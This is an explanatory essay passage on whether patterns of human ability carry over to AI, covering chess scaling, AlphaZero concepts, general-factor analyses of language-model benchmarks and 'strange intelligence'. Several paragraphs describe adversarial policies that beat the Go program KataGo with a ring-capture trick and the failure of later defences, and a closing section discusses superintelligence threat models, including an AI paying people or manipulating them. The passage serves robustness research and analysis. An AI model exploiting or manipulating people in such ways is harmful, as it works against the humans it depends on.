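However, the historical trend reflects both growing computing power and improvements in programming methods over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues find that computing power explains 88 per cent of the variation in chess strength. The forum post *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports matches between old and new versions of the program Stockfish and attributes only 30 to 50 per cent of the progress to computing power. Thompson and colleagues themselves mention a study according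 to which a modern program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at about Kasparov's level.

Experiments that keep the method fixed avoid this problem. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes programs that learned the board game Hex by playing against themselves. Their ratings rose in line with the logarithm of training computation, at the same rate on boards of different sizes. Neumann and Gros found a similar pattern in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. So the relationship doesn't depend on the timing of new methods.

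Improvement can't continue forever, because no program can do better than perfect play. In 2007 researchers proved that checkers ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so extra computation can't help a program that already plays without mistakes. Nobody knows how far chess programs are from perfect play. The best program in 2021 was rated 3547. If ratings from games between machines are comparable with human ones, Carlsen at his peak would have scored about 2 per cent of the points against it.

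### What AlphaZero could teach grandmasters

A superhuman player might win because it calculates further ahead, or because it knows things about the game that people don't. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They searched the numbers inside its network for patterns that accompanied particular plans. They kept a pattern only if another program could learn it from examples and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

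They then turned these concepts into puzzles for four of the world's strongest grandmasters. Each first tried to find the best move in 12 or 16 positions, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried the same number of new positions involving the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
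| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In total, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. That gain is larger than chance would usually produce, but the study had no comparison group, and the second set of positions may have been easier. Sometimes a grandmaster mentioned AlphaZero's move in his comments but played something else.

AlphaZero often broke rules of thumb that strong human players follow. In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing, which left the opposing king slightly exposed. Several moves later, this would make it worthwhile to give up a queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a terrible exchange. The rule against such exchanges is useful to people because they can seldom calculate the exceptions, so a player who can calculate them needs it less.

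The result suggests that some of what a superhuman system knows is only slightly beyond human experts. It doesn't show how much of the system's knowledge experts could learn, because Schut and colleagues had discarded the concepts that were hard to teach.

### A gap that no strong human player has

A person who can beat professionals at Go doesn't make a beginner's mistakes, but this pattern failed for machines. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Their attacker played huge numbers of games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its training took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

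The attacker loses to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo, which loses to the attacker. Elo ratings can't represent this circle of results because they put all players in a single order. The attacker wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent until just before the attacker captures the ring, often until one move before. Human players see the danger easily. KataGo's rating did not reveal this weakness, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited it, although professionals and enthusiasts had been practising with KataGo since 2019.

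A Go expert on the team learned the trick from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat almost anyone.

More calculation helped KataGo only a little. The attacker won 97 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions for each move. When KataGo examined ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

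KataGo's developer then had the program start a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the attack, and it soon stopped losing to the original attacker. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this and two other defences would stop new attackers. The May 2024 version of KataGo had more than a year of the extra practice, but a new attacker won 56 per cent of games against it by building a larger ring. Another attacker found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo lets it capture two stones for no good reason.

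For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computation, won 81 per cent of games against it at a setting where KataGo is still superhuman. They also tried a different type of neural network, and that program was vulnerable to the ring attack too. They now suspect that the cause is training by self-play, because a program that never builds rings gets no practice against them when it plays itself. No reliable defence seems to have appeared since.

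The comparison with people is not quite fair. Nobody can play a million games against a professional while keeping her from learning, and a human who lost to the ring once would watch for it in the next game. Strong human players may also have weaknesses that such an attack would uncover, but it seems unlikely that a professional has one that a beginner could avoid after a minute's explanation.

KataGo misjudges rings in much the same way each time, so in Hägele and colleagues' terms the error is mostly bias. A system can therefore be far better than people on average and still fail consistently in cases an opponent chooses. This matters for superhuman AI in general, because people or other machines may have reasons to look for such cases.

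### Likeness to humans can rise and then fall

If machines come to resemble people as they approach human ability, they might keep resembling them beyond it. Researchers have tested this with programs that recognise objects in photographs. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used a game in which people mark the parts of a picture that help identify the object, such as an animal's face. It then identified the parts that most affected each of 84 neural networks and scored how closely these matched the parts people marked, with 100 per cent meaning as similar as people are to one another.

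The most human-like network, DenseNet121, scored 38 per cent. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, likeness fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate identified 85.8 per cent of the images but scored only 22 per cent for likeness, the same as a network that identified 63 per cent. All these scores are low, and half of the networks did no better than a map made by averaging people's marks regardless of the picture. Those marks are mostly near the centre.

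Brain recordings show a similar reversal. In the 2010s, networks that recognised objects more accurately also better predicted how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex would respond to a picture. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) tested 135 networks and found that this relationship had reversed. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) put the turning point at about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, where the best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. In a larger collection, 111 networks were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, released in 2023, predicted the neurons' responses no better than a network from 2019.

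The decline seems to have begun well before the networks caught up with people, so passing the human level probably didn't cause it. A better explanation is that the newer networks learned to use clues that people ignore, such as backgrounds and watermarks. These clues help on internet photographs, where an angler is often holding the fish.

Networks can become more accurate and more human-like at the same time. Fel and colleagues retrained four networks to match people's marks as well as to name the objects, and all four improved in both respects. In the 2023 study, networks trained this way also predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons better than any others. The networks had therefore become less human-like because developers rewarded only accuracy.

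Different measures of similarity also give conflicting results. Linsley and colleagues cite earlier work in which more accurate networks made mistakes more like people's. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) argues that a network can predict neural activity well without working as a brain does, and that larger networks may get better at prediction while becoming less like brains in how they work. If so, a high prediction score did not prove that the earlier networks saw as monkeys do.

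Language models have shown a similar rise and fall in how closely they match human readers. People read a word more slowly when it is hard to predict from the words before it. Researchers measure this unpredictability with surprisal, which is 1 bit for a word that a model gives a one in two chance and 10 bits for a word it gives a one in 1,024 chance. Among small models, the surprisals of those that predicted text better also matched human reading times better. In 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler tested larger models, including a family of eight with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. Within that family, surprisals matched reading times less well as model size increased.

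The larger models predicted some words too well to match human readers. A rare name may slow a person down, but a model can predict it easily if it appeared thousands of times in the training text. In a second study that year, Oh and Schuler found that models' predictions best matched human reading times after about two billion tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of one), and that the match then declined. Two billion tokens is roughly what a person could read in 34 years at eight hours a day. Today's leading models are trained on thousands of times as much.

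Kuribayashi and colleagues complicated this further in 2025 by taking predictions from the middle of large models' processing instead of the end. These predictions matched reading times at least as well as the small models' predictions did. A large model may therefore do something human-like before it reaches a final answer that is not human-like.

### What single skills leave out

The pattern that lasted best, the gain from extra computation, comes from the structure of the games. The patterns that failed depended on how people learn. Human Go players meet rings of stones early and remember them, and human readers see a limited number of rare names in a lifetime. The rule that strong players avoid beginners' mistakes was about as reliable as any fact about human skill, but it failed for machines. How reliably a pattern holds among people is therefore a poor guide to whether machines will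 share it.

Chess and Go are unusually favourable to machines, because a program can play millions of games against itself and learn at once who won each. A system meant to reform a country's hospitals cannot practise this way and may wait years to find out whether a decision was good, so its performance might not rise as smoothly with computation. AI Impacts also expects that general intelligence may behave differently from the skills it studied, partly because training may matter less for general intelligence.

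The known cases also reflect a selection effect, because people recognise that a machine has passed them mainly where results are easy to check. Nearly all of these cases are games and tests with clear answers, which are also the tasks where developers can most easily train a machine to improve. Skill at negotiation or at choosing research topics could follow other patterns, and it would be harder to notice when a machine had passed the best people.

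Superhuman performance at a single skill gives almost no evidence about whether greater intelligence makes behaviour more or less coherent. The rules of Go give KataGo a single fixed aim, and every game ends within a few hundred moves. KataGo never has to choose between finishing the game and doing something more important, so it cannot be scattered in the way people expect of a brilliant professor. A machine with general ability would have to make such choices all the time.

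## Whether AI abilities rise together as human abilities do

The Go program KataGo can't write a letter, and nobody expects its skill at Go to extend to other tasks. People who are good at one mental task, however, tend to be good at others, and this is one of the best-supported patterns in psychology. Anyone who forecasts that a machine superhuman at mathematics will soon be superhuman at persuasion is assuming that the same pattern holds for AI.

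### How psychologists extract *g*

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on quite different mental tests were positively correlated, and he proposed that a single general ability, *g*, contributed to performance on all of them. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. They report that *g* typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in people's scores.

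To extract *g*, a researcher computes the correlation between every pair of tests, then finds the weighted average of the tests that captures as much as possible of the variation in all of them. Statisticians call this average the first principal component. If every pair of k tests correlates at r, its share of the variation is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first principal component accounts for 60 per cent of the variance with five tests and 51 per cent with fifty. Factor analysis leaves out variation peculiar to one test, such as lucky guesses, and gives 50 per cent in both cases. So with only a few tests, principal component analysis makes the general factor look larger than factor analysis does.

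The general factor of human intelligence, *g*, depends little on which tests a psychologist picks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a comparison in which the general factors from independently built sets of tests correlated above 0.95.

### What might cause the correlations

Krakauer separates the statistical pattern of human abilities rising together, which hardly anyone disputes, from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. Spearman thought this capacity was a kind of mental energy. Later psychologists have suggested processing speed or a particular brain network.

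Correlations between tests can also be explained without a general capacity. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on many small processes, and that tests correlate because they share some of them. Suppose people have 1,000 unrelated skills and each test uses a random 500. Any two tests then share about 250 skills, half of what each one uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5, which is close to the actual human figure.

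In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues suggested that improving one ability helps others improve. A child who reads well learns more history, which makes the next book easier to read. In an invented example, people have unrelated talents for reading and arithmetic, but every unit of skill in one adds 0.27 units to the other. The two skills end up correlated at about 0.5.

These explanations fit the same human correlations but lead to different forecasts for machines. If a single capacity underlies every skill, engineers who increase it will improve all skills at once. If tests draw on many small processes and share some of them, an improvement will spread only to tasks that use the improved processes. If one ability helps another develop, the forecast depends on how the machine learns. Reading helps a child learn arithmetic, but a program with a built-in calculator gains arithmetic without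 any reading.

### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

Spearman also noticed that test scores correlate less with one another among people of higher ability. He compared this to diminishing returns in economics. The more general ability people have, he argued, the less a further amount adds to their scores, so differences between them depend more on special talents. In 1989 Detterman and Daniel divided test-takers by ability and found the strongest correlations in the lowest group. A 2017 meta-analysis by Blum and Holling also found that correlations decline as ability rises.

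Tests of the wrong difficulty can also make abilities look less correlated among able people. If an arithmetic test is too easy, able people all score 19 or 20 out of 20, and one careless slip separates them. Their arithmetic scores will hardly correlate with their scores on other tests, but weaker people's scores, which range from 5 to 18, still will. Murray, Dixon and Johnson argued in 2013 that skewed scores of this kind could account for Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Correlations probably do weaken as ability rises, but it is uncertain by how much.

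If the law holds above the human range, a superhuman machine's abilities would be only weakly correlated, so knowing that it was brilliant at mathematics would tell us little about how persuasive it was. It is impossible to say how far above the human range this would happen, partly because IQ has no defined meaning at those levels.

The law also doesn't predict that a superhuman machine will be weak at anything. Correlations describe how members of a group differ, not how high the group scores. Suppose people average 100 on each of ten tests, with a standard deviation of 15, while a group of machines averages 200 with a standard deviation of 5. The machines' scores on different tests could be uncorrelated, leaving no general factor among them, and each machine would still beat practically every human on all ten tests.

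### General factors in language models

Researchers have run the same analysis on AI by treating language models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, concluded that models' abilities do not reduce to a single one. Three factors explained the scores of 29 models better than one did, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting text) and reasoning. The statistical fit was poor with so few models.

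Ilić and Gignac instead found a strong general factor. They started with 3,862 models from a public repository and cut the list to 591, because many were slight variations on each other. All 12 tests correlated positively with one another, at 0.73 on average.

Most other analyses agree with them. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) report a dominant first factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Krakauer and Kearns, 2026) also reports one, using 19 sets of questions on subjects such as sarcasm and logical deduction.

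| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% (one of three factors) |
| *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variation that tests share |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
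| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The result of Burnell and colleagues conflicts with the others less than it seems. Their method divides up what the three factors have in common, which hides a general factor. Their tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, so by the formula above, a single principal component would have captured at least about 58 per cent of the variation. Human abilities also fall into groups, such as verbal and spatial skills, but still correlate across them.

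The general factor therefore looks stronger in language models than in people. Part of the difference comes from measurement error, which is lower for models because they can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. The tests that Ilić and Gignac used had a median reliability of 0.97, while they think human subtests probably have 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Correcting for this noise raises the correlation between tests from about 0.48 to 0.61 in people but only from 0.73 to 0.75 in models, which removes nearly half of the gap. The models' tests were also more alike than the parts of a good human battery, since none required spatial ability.

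Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in one subject therefore predicts its rank in another almost as well as it predicts its rank on a second test of the same subject. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component in benchmark scores and a second that was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on the second component were good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and, apparently, at mathematics.

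### Size, release dates and shared training

If a psychologist tested five-year-olds together with fifteen-year-olds, vocabulary would correlate strongly with both arithmetic and shoe size, because all three increase with age. Samples of language models have a similar problem. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time from his data, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, which still leaves a large general factor.

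Model size has a similar effect. In Kearns's data, the number of parameters accounted for about 47 per cent of the variation in models' scores on the dominant factor. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, about the level found in people.

Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for size. When Kearns allowed size to influence abilities and performance to rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, two factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variation. But the S-shaped curve alone gave almost the same split, 41 and 37 per cent. The dominant factor therefore seems to depend more on the straight-line assumption than Kearns's argument implies.

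Shared training also makes models alike. Krakauer notes that they learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that companies train them with the known benchmarks in mind. If a company improves its model's mathematics, coding and science before each release, the three scores will rise together even if the skills have nothing in common inside the model.

A general factor that comes from size is still useful for predicting that a bigger model will improve broadly, because larger models are better at most things. But it supports narrower forecasts than human *g* might suggest. For example, it gives hardly any reason to expect that extra training in mathematics would make a model more persuasive.

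### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer reports a trend that resembles Spearman's law. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent among seven models from the following months, and 64 per cent among four models from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that AI is becoming more varied as companies build models specialised in reasoning.

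The last figure is not evidence of this. If four models had unrelated scores on four tests, the first component would still account for about 60 per cent of the variance on average, because so few points nearly always correlate somewhat by chance. Krakauer himself says four models are too few to confirm a change. The newest models also score near the maximum on some older benchmarks, which weakens correlations, as happens when people take an arithmetic test that is too easy for them.

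Krakauer also looked for trade-offs between skills by subtracting the general factor from models' scores on five benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores were negative. But the component he subtracted weights the five tests almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must add up to nearly zero, and a model above zero on one test has to be below zero on others. This alone makes the average correlation about −0.25, and his average was −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Contest mathematics scores still rose with graduate-level science scores, and school arithmetic scores with scores for writing short programs, which suggests that models have at least two groups of skills.

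### Strange intelligence

A benchmark that every model fails can't contribute to a general factor, because it shows no differences between models. A general factor among models therefore doesn't show that they resemble people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which tries to place people and AI models on one scale, encounters the problem that some benchmarks are trivial for humans but hard for models.

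Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it mixes superhuman and subhuman performance in ways unfamiliar in people, sometimes within one subject. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes chatbots as "savant" systems that far exceed people at some tasks but struggle with others, such as counting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel attribute the strangeness to how differently AI systems originate and are built. Octopuses have very different brains from people but, like people, have to find food and mates, which AI systems don't.

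One of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples is a program that recognises objects in photographs. Changing a picture in ways no person can see may lead it to call a strawberry a toy poodle. They cite a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, which found that such programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people don't perceive, although critics have taken the errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. People also make mistakes that would look ridiculous to a mind built differently, as optical illusions show.

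They also say that combining all of a system's abilities into one score requires arbitrary choices. In an invented example, a specialist scores 95 on language and 20 on vision, while an all-rounder scores 60 on both. The specialist wins by 72.5 to 60 if language counts for 70 per cent of the total, but loses by 60 to 42.5 if it counts for 30 per cent.

This argument is strongest when abilities are weakly correlated, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely partly on the psychologist Howard Gardner's claim that human skills correlate poorly. The evidence on *g* contradicts that claim for the skills that mental tests measure, and abilities correlate even more strongly across language models. So a single score loses less information about how models compare with each other than Chilson and Schwitzgebel imply, though it can lose a lot about how a model compares with a person.

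A single score also makes it hard to say how much more capable one model is than another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* observes that someone who gets six answers out of ten isn't 50 per cent better at mathematics than someone who gets four. In Epoch AI's capability index, as in IQ, the size of each step depends on assumptions used to build the scale. Such an index can rank models, but it doesn't show whether the latest improvement was twice as large as the one before.

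### Surpassing people without a single scale

Kevin Kelly goes further and claims that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, he says nobody could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He expects AI to be similarly varied, because engineers can't optimise everything at once and a general-purpose machine will perform worse than specialised ones.

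But some comparisons don't need a single scale. A system that scored 96 on language and 70 on vision would beat both the specialist and the all-rounder, whatever weight anyone gave the two skills. "Smarter than humans" has a clear meaning for a machine that is better at every task on an agreed list, even if nobody can say by how much. Kelly's point about specialisation is also weaker for a machine that can use other programs, because it could run a chess engine instead of having to outplay one.

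Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accept that intelligence isn't one quantity. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the book's website, also grants that greater intelligence may not always bring more power. But it argues that humans are far beyond chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and that a similar gap could open between AI and humans. Kelly's squirrel is a good example, since people can cut down the wood it lives in however well it remembers its acorns.

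The reply shows that a machine with some weaknesses could still dominate people, but it doesn't show that one will. A weakness matters most when a plan can't succeed without the missing skill. Suppose a plan has five steps, and a person has a 60 per cent chance of completing each one. The person will complete the plan about 8 per cent of the time. A machine has a 99 per cent chance on each of the first four steps but only a 5 per cent chance on the last, so it succeeds about 5 per cent of the time. If it can pay the person to do the last step, its chance rises to about 58 per cent. A strange intelligence may therefore be much more capable with human help than without it.

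The dispute also affects forecasts of rapid self-improvement. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 forum post, argues that Bostrom's case for dangerous superintelligence uses "intelligence" in different senses at different steps. It says that explosive growth requires intelligence to be one measurable quantity, while an AI that can both hack computers and manipulate people needs the full range of human abilities. A commenter called the single quantity a red herring, because an AI could improve several abilities at once. That is a fair answer, but forecasters then have to explain why each ability their forecast depends on would improve, since getting better at designing AI might do little to make a system better at manipulation.

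### What one result shows about a person and about an AI

When a woman passes a law exam, her employer can infer a lot beyond her knowledge of the law. Some of this rests on *g*. If two abilities correlate at 0.5, someone three standard deviations above average on one has about a 96 per cent chance of being above average on the other. But much of it rests on abilities that law exams don't test because nearly all adults have them, such as recognising a client they met yesterday, reading a clock and noticing a fire alarm.

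An AI that passes the same exam may lack any of them. Its result is good evidence of how it would do on similar exams, and some evidence of how it compares with other models on different tests. With a correlation of 0.73 between two tests, a model three standard deviations above the average model on one should be about 2.2 above it on the other. But suppose the second test is a visual puzzle on which people average 90 per cent and models average 20 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 points among models. The model would then be expected to score only about 42 per cent.

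A failure is also harder to interpret in an AI. An adult who can't count the letters in a short word probably has difficulty with many other things. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a bizarre failure like this doesn't show that an AI lacks general intelligence, and KataGo's losses to a simple trick support them. But they go too far in ruling out any inference from one capacity to a system's overall abilities. A model that does much worse than its contemporaries on one benchmark will probably do worse than them on others. If all of them fail a task, however, that reveals little about their other abilities.

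The failure still matters for any job that includes the task. A hospital can normally trust a brilliant diagnostician to read a decimal point correctly. If an AI diagnosed rare diseases better than any doctor, the hospital would still have to test whether the AI could read decimal points before letting it set doses.
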